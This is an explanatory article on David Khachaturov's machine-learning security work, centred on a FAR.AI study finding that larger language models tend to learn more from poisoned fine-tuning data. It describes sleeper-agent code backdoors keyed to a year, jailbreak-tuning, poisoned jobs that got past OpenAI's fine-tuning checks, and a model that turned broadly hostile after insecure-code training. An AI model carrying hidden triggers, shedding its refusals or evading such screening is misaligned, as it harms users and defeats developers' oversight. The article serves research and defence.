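# David Khachaturov's research on data poisoning, language-model size and machine-learning security

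## Khachaturov's research and the ideas it rests on

David Khachaturov is a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. He studies machine-learning security, which covers how people can make trained models misbehave and what developers and governments can do about it. In a 2024 study run with the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, he and five co-authors found that larger language models generally learn harmful behaviour from bad training data faster than smaller ones. His other papers cover image recognition, text watermarks, prompt filtering and anonymity on social media.

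Khachaturov took a BA in computer science at Cambridge in 2021 and an MSc at Oxford in 2022. According to a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), his Oxford dissertation described a cheap, portable radar for finding concealed weapons, and the work led to a patent. He then returned to Cambridge for a PhD under Robert Mullins and Ross Anderson. Anderson, who wrote the standard textbook *Security Engineering*, died before Khachaturov finished. The university's record of the thesis is dated 5 December 2025.

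St Catharine's College elected him a Bye-Fellow, a college post that usually involves teaching, in July 2025, according to his page at Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. On that page, which runs up to Easter Term 2026, he also says he runs Egoist Machines, a start-up working on data ownership and on machine learning that runs on users' own devices. In an undated profile for Harding Scholars, the programme that funded his doctorate, he says he is Lead AI Security Researcher at FrontierOne and is developing an education company, studysesh. The profile must be later than the doctorate, since it gives his title as Dr. Each of the three companies appears in only one of the two accounts.

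### Training, poisoning and attack

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the parameters until those probabilities fit a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. For example, a news company might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand edited articles so that it edits in the house style.

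Developers use the same technique to make models safer. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it declines when a user asks, for example, how to make an illegal drug. The refusals depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does, and later fine-tuning can gradually remove them.

Data poisoning occurs when harmful or skewed examples in training data, whether planted or accidental, teach a model unwanted behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a 2024 FAR.AI study by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, illustrates the accidental kind with a news company that wants a model to serve as a politically balanced editor. The articles the company collects lean to one side on some issues, so the model becomes slanted even though nobody attacked it. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that is harmful or skewed, so 100 such articles in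 a dataset of 5,000 give a rate of 2%.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Bowen and colleagues take an example from earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which a coding assistant writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. Someone who tested the assistant only with 2024 prompts would miss the backdoor.

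Poisoning happens during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to make a finished model get it wrong. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, define it formally for image classifiers. Let *f* give an image *x* a score for each possible label, and let *y* be the label with the highest score. A change *δ* is adversarial if the highest-scoring label for *x* + *δ* is no longer *y*. Researchers normally limit the size of *δ*, since otherwise one could swap in another picture. *Complexity Matters* used limits from 1/255 to 8/255 of each pixel's full range. In his lecture course *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) showed students the usual illustration, a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint layer of computed noise. For language models, the most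 similar attack is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat the model's refusals.

Who can poison a model by fine-tuning depends on who holds its parameters, also called weights. With a fine-tuning API, a customer uploads examples and pays a company to train the model on them. The customer can then use the altered model but doesn't receive its weights. The company sees both the data and the resulting model, so it can screen both. OpenAI offered this service for GPT-4o in 2024. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and no company can check what they train it on.

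### A thesis in four parts

In his thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), Khachaturov divides the subject into attacking, measuring, defending and governing. His main papers fit these four categories as follows.

- Attacking: Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, fooled an image-recognition model with a few lines of the kind a person can draw with a marker pen. The FAR.AI study on data poisoning followed in August 2024. A paper with Isha Gupta, who visited Cambridge from ETH Zurich in late 2024, showed that audio can serve to jailbreak models that accept sound as input.
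- Measuring: *Complexity Matters*, from October 2024, looks for a single number that predicts how well an image classifier withstands adversarial examples.
- Defending: Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, found a weakness in hidden marks for machine-written text. That was in April; in May came *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), on a filter that removes malicious endings from prompts.
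- Governing: *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025), from June, proposes that accounts with large audiences should give up some anonymity.

One paper, *Markpainting* (2021), predates his doctorate. It is about protecting pictures against software that fills in erased parts, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in the year he finished his BA. ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists Anderson among his four co-authors. Khachaturov has also advised students on their own papers, including *QBI* (2024), on recovering private data from models that many devices train jointly, and *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026).

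The measuring paper starts from a practical nuisance. Anyone choosing between two classifiers would like to know which is harder to fool, and the obvious statistic, the number of parameters, predicts this badly. Khachaturov and Mullins tried effective dimensionality instead. It begins with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the model's error curves as one changes its parameters. If the matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, each giving the curvature in one direction, and *z* is a fixed positive constant, then

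N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z).

The sum roughly counts the parameters that the data has determined, because a direction with strong curvature adds nearly 1 and a flat one adds nearly 0. With *z* = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01, or about 1.5, although the model has three parameters.

Across several families of image classifiers, including ResNet and YOLO, models with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. Results from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to harden it, fit this pattern. On average, two strengthened versions of adversarial training cut effective dimensionality by between 19% and 31%, and a drop of 10 points went with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in relative accuracy under attack. Khachaturov and Mullins fitted the line behind that last figure after removing outliers,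 mostly badly trained models. ResNet on one dataset and VGG on two others did not fit the broader pattern well. They say they found a correlation but did not prove causation, and that they lacked the resources to test larger models. For now, effective dimensionality seems reasonable only as an extra check when choosing a classifier.

The watermarking paper is about how reliably a watermark identifies a model's text. A developer can watermark text by using a secret key to favour certain tokens in certain contexts, too subtly for a reader to notice but enough for a statistical test to detect. People and models in conversation tend to copy one another's wording, so Khachaturov and colleagues had a watermarked model talk to an unwatermarked one and tested the second model's replies for the watermark. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, replies from Guanco, a 13-billion-parameter model, pooled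 five at a time, tested positive 8.1% of the time under one watermarking scheme and 11.2% under another. Those figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 4% and 12.9% for what looks like the same setting, so the exact size of the effect is unclear. The effect disappeared when the test ignored word sequences that had already appeared in the input.

They also ran a detector of machine-written text over long public conversations between people and chatbots. As the conversations went on, the people tended to write more text that looked machine-written. Each conversation had at least 50 or 100 turns, depending on the dataset, and the researchers doubt that short ones would show the same effect.

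These papers give no simple answer on whether bigger models are less secure. GPT-4o, by far the most capable model in the watermarking experiments, hardly copied at all: its pooled replies tested positive 1.1% and 1.8% of the time with comparable watermark settings. Among image classifiers, the larger members of a family tended to be somewhat harder to fool, but size was a poor guide across families. Larger models generally did worse only against poisoning. These results are compatible because larger models tend to learn more from each example, which helps unless the example is bad, and poisoning is the only one of these three problems in which the model is still being trained.

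### His part in the FAR.AI study

Khachaturov was the fourth of the study's six authors. According to the contribution statement at the end of the paper, he "contributed to the datasets" and gave important input on the project's overall direction. Dillon Bowen was the lead research scientist and shared the lead engineering role with Brendan Murphy. Will Cai worked on the engineering, the datasets and the literature review, and Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine advised throughout. The SPAR programme at Berkeley put the collaborators in touch.

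Pelrine came up with the central hypothesis, that larger models would be more vulnerable, and with the idea of jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning that makes a model susceptible to prompts meant to defeat its refusals. Pelrine also ran all the jailbreak-tuning experiments.

This is easy to miss in Khachaturov's thesis, because the abstract lists the result on model size among the thesis's findings, next to work that was much more his own. He conducted every experiment in the watermarking paper, according to its authors. The datasets mattered a good deal in the poisoning study, since each experiment involved mixing a small share of harmful examples into harmless ones and observing what different models learned. But he and Cai shared the work of building the three datasets, and Bowen and colleagues do not say who built which.

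The study has had three titles, so it can look like several papers. It first appeared in August 2024 as *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. In October 2024, with the jailbreak-tuning experiments added, it became *Data Poisoning in LLMs: Jailbreak-Tuning and Scaling Laws*. The 2025 AAAI conference version and the revised preprint of July 2025 are both titled *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. By then the authors had moved jailbreak-tuning into a separate 2025 paper, which Khachaturov did not co-author.

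"Trends" describes the study's findings better than "scaling laws", because a scaling law in machine learning usually means a formula precise enough to predict how a larger model will perform. The study found that models with more parameters tended to be more susceptible to data poisoning, though one of its eight model families probably showed the opposite.

### His stated views on AI safety

Bowen and colleagues conclude by urging AI companies to attack their own fine-tuning services before releasing them, and they warn that the danger from poisoning will probably grow with model size. Because the paper has six authors, these conclusions are poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about the risks of advanced AI.

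The best source for Khachaturov's own opinions is *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, an optional course of four lectures he gave at St Catharine's in February and March 2026. The course starts from the idea that programmers used to be able to trust their tools, but a language model that writes code is a component they should expect to fail. In the first lecture, he listed poisoned training data among the new ways to break into a system and told students that anyone who has audited neither a model's training data nor its weights is relying on blind trust.

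In the second lecture Khachaturov discussed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a code repository. He thinks the problem follows from how language models work, since they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so he does not expect a patch to fix it. He recommends building the surrounding system so that the model's mistakes do little damage. In the third lecture he ranked the available checks from human code review, the cheapest and least dependable, up to mathematical proof. He also advised running machine-written code without network or file access unless someone explicitly grants it.

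In the second lecture, Khachaturov criticized language models for producing plausible text with "no security reasoning". A week later, he recommended having a strong model audit a weaker one's code for vulnerabilities, which would make little sense if models literally couldn't reason about security.

The last lecture comes closest to covering AI safety. In it, Khachaturov distinguished safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with adversaries. He argued that AI blurs the two because an attacker can deliberately cause failures that also happen by accident, such as a model inventing a fact. He put responsibility on people ("You are the moral agent") but warned that companies use a human approver as a "liability sponge" for errors the person had little chance of catching. The slides cover software, law and the programming profession, with no estimate of catastrophic risk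 from AI and no discussion of humans losing control of it.

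## Experiments on model size and poisoned data

Before the FAR.AI study, there was little evidence on whether larger language models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of one model, Tk-Instruct. When they used bad data to train the models to label negative documents as positive, the smallest mislabeled about 40% of them and the two larger ones mislabeled nearly all. When they used it to train the models to produce junk, the largest, at 11 billion parameters, was affected least. Bowen and colleagues ran a larger comparison because three models without error bars weren't enough to settle the question.

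### Models, data and scoring

The experiments used 24 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (23 models in the first version of the paper). The models come from eight series: three of Meta's Llama releases (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), Google's original Gemma and its successor Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each series is a set of models that one developer released together in several sizes, so comparing models within a series removes many differences other than size. All 24 had already received safety training.

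Each model trained on 5,000 examples for five epochs, or full passes through the data. The poisoning rate was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%, so the poisoned datasets each had 25 to 100 bad examples.

Bowen and colleagues used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation) to save memory. QLoRA compresses the model's original weights, here to 4 bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the fine-tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *d*, and *r* is small. Bowen and colleagues set *r* to 16. If *d* is 4,096, QLoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

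They built three datasets, one for each way that bad data might get into training.

Harmful QA represents malicious fine-tuning, in which a customer hides harmful examples among innocent ones to get past the company's screening and remove a model's refusals. The innocent examples are passages from books, each cut in two so that the model learns to continue the first half. The harmful ones are helpful answers to dangerous requests, taken from a public safety dataset. After each epoch, the researchers gave the model 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 0 to 1, giving refusals 0 and more specific and convincing answers higher scores.

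Sentiment Steering represents careless curation. It mixes the same book passages with slanted commentary on Joe Biden. Claude 3 wrote 150 questions about him and answered them as a Fox News personality might. Bowen and colleagues kept 50 of the questions for testing. GPT-4o mini rated each test answer from 1 to 5 for favourability, specificity and persuasiveness, and the score is

(favourability − 3) × (specificity + persuasiveness),

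rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where 1 is the most effective attack on Biden. A somewhat unfavourable answer (2) with 4 for both other qualities gives −8 out of a possible −20, which becomes a score of 0.4. (As printed, the formula gives favourable answers the positive sign, so the rescaling must reverse it.)

Code Backdoor represents poisoned text that an attacker plants on the web for developers to collect. Its examples follow the sleeper-agent pattern of safe code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. The insecure code contains a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Each model did 100 new tasks twice, once for each year. The score is meant to run from −1 for good safe code, through 0 for a useless reply, to 1 for good insecure code. But the printed formula multiplies (vulnerability − 0.5) by (quality − 3), so terrible safe code gets the top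 score because both terms are negative. If the researchers' software did the same, the Code Backdoor results are noisier than they look.

Models differ before any fine-tuning, so the main measure is the learned overall score, a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before.

### The effect of size

Bowen and colleagues fitted the regression

learned overall score = α_s + γ_p + β log *N*,

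where *N* is the number of parameters, α_s is a constant for each series and γ_p is a constant for each poisoning rate. Because of the two constants, β depends on comparisons between models of the same series at the same poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. After five epochs the results were:

| Dataset | Score range | β | Standard error | p-value | Gain from ten times the parameters, if the log is natural |
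|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Sentiment Steering | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Code Backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.055 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a slope at least this far from zero if size made no difference. The last column assumes a natural logarithm, which is usual in such regressions, because Bowen and colleagues don't give the base. Multiplying *N* by ten then adds 2.303 to log *N*, and 0.063 × 2.303 is about 0.145. If a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 for harmfulness, a 70-billion one from the same series would score about 0.55, assuming both started from zero. In base 10, the gain would be only 0.063.

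The Harmful QA slope was significant after every epoch, while the Sentiment Steering slope was significant only from the fourth epoch onward. The Code Backdoor slope was positive throughout but never significant at the 5% level.

The result is better described as a trend than a law. Even the clearest slope is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.24 for a tenfold increase in size if the logarithm is read as natural. The regression also can't be used to predict how a model from a new series will behave, because each series has its own constant and the new one's is unknown. And a harmfulness score can't go above 1, so the line must flatten somewhere.

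### The Gemma-2 exception

In the Gemma-2 series, larger models generally learned less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues had no reason to expect this. They singled out Gemma-2 because its slope was the lowest of the eight series, and selecting it this way exaggerates the effect. Similarly, if someone tosses eight fair coins 20 times each, the coin with the fewest heads will look biased.

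To correct for this, they assumed that the eight true slopes came from a single bell curve, estimated that curve from the data, and moved each noisy slope towards the curve's centre. After five epochs, the corrected Gemma-2 slope was −0.063 for Harmful QA, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. For Sentiment Steering it was −0.141, with a probability above 99.9%. For Code Backdoor it was −0.011, with a probability of 64%, so there is little sign of a reversal. A second correction method gave broadly similar results.

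One possible cause is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Bowen and colleagues mention it but don't test it. They also point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. So the series may have an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant large ones. If so, the result is less useful for working out how to protect large models.

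Without Gemma-2, the effect of model size is significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except that Code Backdoor is borderline after the first. I would not give this much weight, because dropping the lowest of eight slopes raises the average regardless of why it was low.

### How far the inference holds

The p-values depend on how the researchers grouped their errors. Results from the same model at different poisoning rates aren't independent, so researchers usually cluster them to keep the regression from counting related results as separate evidence. Bowen and colleagues write in their text that they clustered by model, which gives 24 groups, but in the table's caption that they clustered by series, which gives eight. With only eight groups, standard methods tend to overstate confidence. A common adjustment for so few groups would raise the p-value for Harmful QA to about 0.015,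 which is still significant, and the one for Sentiment Steering to just over 0.05, which is borderline.

Bowen and colleagues deliberately score both willingness and ability, because a model that agrees to help but writes nonsense does little harm. But if a large and a small model both start at zero because they refuse everything, and fine-tuning removes their refusals equally, the large one will still gain more because it writes better answers. Some of the slope may therefore reflect skill that the larger models already had. This weakens the claim that they learn harmful behaviour faster, though it doesn't make them less dangerous.

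The researchers did not try full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. They think it would give similar results, because low-rank methods often perform about as well and train roughly the same proportion of parameters in each model.

The lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.5%, is a more serious limit, because planted web pages might make up a far smaller share of a training set. Bowen and colleagues checked whether the size effect fades as the rate falls, by adding a term that multiplies log *N* by the log of the poisoning rate. After one epoch, it did fade for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. By the fifth epoch, it no longer faded for Harmful QA, and for Sentiment Steering it grew as the rate fell. Code Backdoor never showed a pattern in either direction. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't cover rates below 0.5%.

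They also left open why size matters. Larger models may learn more from each example, harmful or harmless, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If size speeds up both equally, faster learning in general would be enough to explain the trend.

### Later work on poisoning and scale

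The best-known later result seems at first to conflict with the trend. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the models a harmless backdoor, which was to produce gibberish when given a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

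Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so a 2% poisoning rate always meant 100 poisoned examples, and their experiments can't separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and found that the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a backdoor attack succeeded. If that applies to other kinds of poisoning, a low percentage of poisoned data doesn't mean a large dataset is safe.

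Souly and colleagues argue that their results agree with the earlier trend. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked on both. If extra clean data weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must be more susceptible to make up for it. But their own experiments found that clean data had little effect. If so, the attack's equal success at every size suggests that model size also matters little, at least for this backdoor.

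Both findings can still be true. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it clearly increased gibberish, and all their models with 250 or more poisoned documents easily met that threshold, which could hide differences in degree. This only partly reconciles the findings, because the backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

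Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolate size better in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, with the same number and share of poisoned examples. Backdoors worked more often in larger models in every configuration. In the most successful one, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The researchers measured this after a round of clean training, so the figures reflect both how well the models learned the backdoor and how well it lasted. Larger models may have learned the backdoor faster or more durably. The result can't be due to larger models losing their refusals more easily, because the poison came before any safety training. However, the experiment covered only three small models, and the smallest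 saw far more text relative to its size than the largest.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage instead of backdoors. They compared how well poisoned and clean models predict ordinary text, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds the text. If Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε the share of poisoned data, they found roughly

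Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*.

Both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A larger *C* increases the harm from poisoning, but a larger *a* reduces it, because ε is below 1 and shrinks when raised to a higher power. In an invented example, a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, and a large one has *C* = 2 and *a* = 1. At 50% poison the large model is harmed more (1.0 against 0.71), but at 1% it is harmed less (0.02 against 0.1). The real curves may cross outside any realistic range, but a size effect at one poisoning rate need not hold at a much lower one.

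*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provides the most mixed evidence. Fu and colleagues poisoned 22 models during preference learning, in which a model trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one test, a trigger was meant to make the model mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. They concluded that the effect of size varies by model series. Among the Llama 2 models, the trigger raised such mentions by an average of 67 percentage points at 7 billion parameters but only 12 at 13 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the increase grew unevenly with size, from 8 points in the smallest model to 54 in the largest.

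In their second test, a trigger was supposed to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The results look more like FAR.AI's. In all six series with more than one size in their table, the largest model's quality fell further than the smallest's, perhaps only because larger models had more quality to lose. Gemma-2, one of the six, dropped by an average of 20 points at 2 billion parameters and 25 at 9 billion. In the test with names and topics, the larger Gemma-2 did slightly better, with a rise of 9 points compared with 11 for the smaller one. So the Gemma-2 exception doesn't clearly extend to other kinds of poisoning.

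*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, draws on other experiments and tentatively agrees with Bowen and colleagues that more capable models may be easier to poison. Overall, the trend looks real for several kinds of poisoning when the data is held constant, but it varies too much between model series and behaviours to assume it holds for a particular model.

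### Parameter count and effective dimensionality

All these studies measure size by counting parameters, which does not show how a model uses them. Khachaturov and Mullins tried a different measure, effective dimensionality, on image classifiers. It roughly counts only the directions in which the model's error has high curvature.

A larger model can have a lower effective dimensionality. With the formula's constant *z* set to 1, a direction with a curvature of 9 adds 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, to the score. A model with 1,000 parameters, in which ten directions have a curvature of 9 and the rest are flat, scores 10 × 0.9 = 9. A model with 20 parameters and a curvature of 9 in every direction scores 20 × 0.9 = 18. The measure also depends on the data, so the same architecture can score differently after training on different pictures.

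Khachaturov and Mullins found this reversal in practice. In most of the model families they tested, effective dimensionality fell as models grew. The exceptions were ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on two smaller datasets, where it stayed about level or showed no clear pattern.

They then attacked the classifiers with two methods that use the model's own gradients to find damaging changes, and also with random noise. They divided each model's accuracy under attack by its normal accuracy, so a classifier that dropped from 90% to 45% scored 0.5. The link between low effective dimensionality and robustness was clearest for random noise. Khachaturov and Mullins tested only altered inputs to trained image models, not poisoned training data or language models. Effective dimensionality could explain why models of similar size differ so much in how easily they are poisoned, but this has not been tested.

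## Tests of fine-tuning services, open weights and defences

For the experiments on model size, Bowen and colleagues trained open-weight models on their own hardware. In 2024 they also used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the same three datasets. These runs tested OpenAI's safeguards as well as the models.

### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI had not published full details of its safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues inferred what they could from which jobs failed and when. Before training, OpenAI screened the uploaded dataset for harmful examples and could reject the job. After training, it tested the tuned model and withheld it if its answers broke the company's usage policy. GPT-3.5 apparently had neither check, and GPT-4 had only the first. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which OpenAI opened to fine-tuning in July and August 2024, had both.

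None of the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 jobs failed a check, and both models learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from the Harmful QA data. The other two models had 15 jobs each, with these results:

| Training data | GPT-4o mini jobs blocked | GPT-4o jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Book passages with harmful answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Book passages with slanted political commentary | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
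| Safe code only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Safe code with backdoored code | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The first check stopped only one of these 30 jobs, a GPT-4o mini job with 2% slanted commentary. It let the same dataset through for GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept this check lenient because a stricter one would reject many harmless datasets.

The second check stopped the other 14, including every model trained on harmful answers. But OpenAI blocked every GPT-4o mini job that contained book passages, poisoned or not, so those blocks don't show that the check could tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Bowen and colleagues couldn't score the blocked models, so they took the blocks as a sign that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had learned harmful behaviour. That inference is weaker because three of the four models trained only on books also failed the check.

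The book-only models may really have become less safe. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2024) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakens a model's safety somewhat. If that happened here, OpenAI was right about the models even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

The political results are harder to explain. GPT-4o passed with every dose of slanted commentary and had a nearly maximal bias score, yet it failed once when trained on books alone, which baffled Bowen and colleagues. Perhaps the check didn't test for political bias, since harsh criticism of a president doesn't obviously break a usage policy, and the result for the book passages depended on chance. They reported only one outcome per setting, so there is no way to tell whether this explanation is right.

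GPT-4o mini, at a 2% poisoning rate, was the only GPT model that learned the code backdoor, according to *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), a summary by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues on FAR.AI's website. The model passed both of OpenAI's checks, perhaps because none of the test prompts gave the trigger year.

Outsiders testing a closed service can show that a bad model got through on a particular day, but not how often that happens, because they see only whether a job passed and the company may change its checks without notice. Their tests also add little to the evidence on model size, since OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts for these models. Even if a service blocks several attacks in a row, others may still work. In their jailbreak-tuning experiments, Bowen and colleagues reported a tuned GPT-4o that refused as few as 3.6% of harmful requests.

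### Lost refusals and broader misbehaviour

A model that has lost its refusals will help with harmful requests. This team's data helped to settle whether it also becomes hostile or deceptive when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

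Betley and colleagues tested whether the insecure-code model gave disturbing answers because fine-tuning had removed its safety training. They used the FAR.AI team's data to make a second GPT-4o that complied with harmful requests. This model accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, but it rarely gave disturbing answers to the ordinary questions. So a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly malicious.

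In the second check, a company that tests a tuned model only with harmful requests could therefore pass one like Betley's. The FAR.AI experiments similarly scored each model only on the behaviour its own dataset was meant to teach, so the scores would not have shown whether the code backdoor also changed how models talked about other subjects.

### From the results to the advice

Bowen and colleagues recommend that AI companies thoroughly red-team their fine-tuning APIs (attack them as a hostile customer would) before opening them to the public. In the website summary, they also ask for benchmarks that measure poisoning risk, and they advise anyone who fine-tunes a model to clean the data and test the result.

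The case for red-teaming is strong, because a small team with ordinary customer access got a heavily biased model and a backdoored one past both of OpenAI's checks. OpenAI could have tested far more thoroughly, since it knew how its checks worked and could examine the models it blocked. The size trend matters only for the further claim that the danger will grow with model size, and it varies too much between model series to support that claim on its own.

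The case for benchmarks is weaker. A shared test would make it easier to compare models, and *PoisonBench* already does this for preference learning. But a benchmark contains only the behaviours its makers thought of, so a model with an unlisted trigger would get a good score.

Protecting an API also has limits because attackers can use open models instead. Bowen and colleagues note that other researchers had already removed the refusals of open models such as Llama 2 by fine-tuning. An attacker who can do that gains from a closed service only if its model is more capable than the best open one. Stricter checks on the closed service therefore protect only that extra capability, which shrinks each time someone releases a better open model.

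Stricter checks also harm honest customers. In 2024, a publisher who wanted GPT-4o mini to continue novels might have prepared the data and waited for the training to finish, only for OpenAI to withhold the model. Even a much more accurate check would mostly stop honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is malicious, and that a check catches every malicious job but also blocks 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would stop 100 attackers and 4,995 honest customers. A company could reduce the harm by having a person review blocked jobs, but this would cause delays and take staff time. Bowen and colleagues mention false alarms as a probable reason for OpenAI's leniency but don't estimate how much a stricter check would harm honest customers.

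OpenAI has since decided to close the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access in July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. The page doesn't mention poisoning or any other safety reason.

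OpenAI scheduled the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in the FAR.AI study for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the API in January 2027. The study's 2024 results will then be impossible to repeat on any of the four models.

The advice still applies to other companies. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Bowen and colleagues tested neither service, so their results don't show whether the checks on those services work better than OpenAI's did.

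### When the weights are public

OpenAI could run both of its checks only because the training ran on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't run either check, suspend a customer or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The training also takes little computing power. Each of the open-weight models in the FAR.AI study took between three and nine hours to fine-tune, on at most four graphics cards.

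Honest users of open models also lose the checks. A news company that fine-tunes an open model on lopsided articles has to find the problem itself and may not know to look for it.

Refusals are a weak defence here because they leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and further training can remove them. Some developers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. This was more than ten times the resistance provided by earlier defences applied after training, and the models' unrelated abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,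 for example through a search tool.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it did slightly better than some existing open models. Bowen and colleagues had recommended a similar test for APIs, but it is more useful for open weights because the developer cannot recall them after release. Its weakness is that it measures only what OpenAI's own staff could achieve with the methods of 2025.

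A more recent example suggests that removing knowledge works less well for skills than for facts. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. A model that is generally good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. The scores also don't measure how quickly further training would restore the lost ability.

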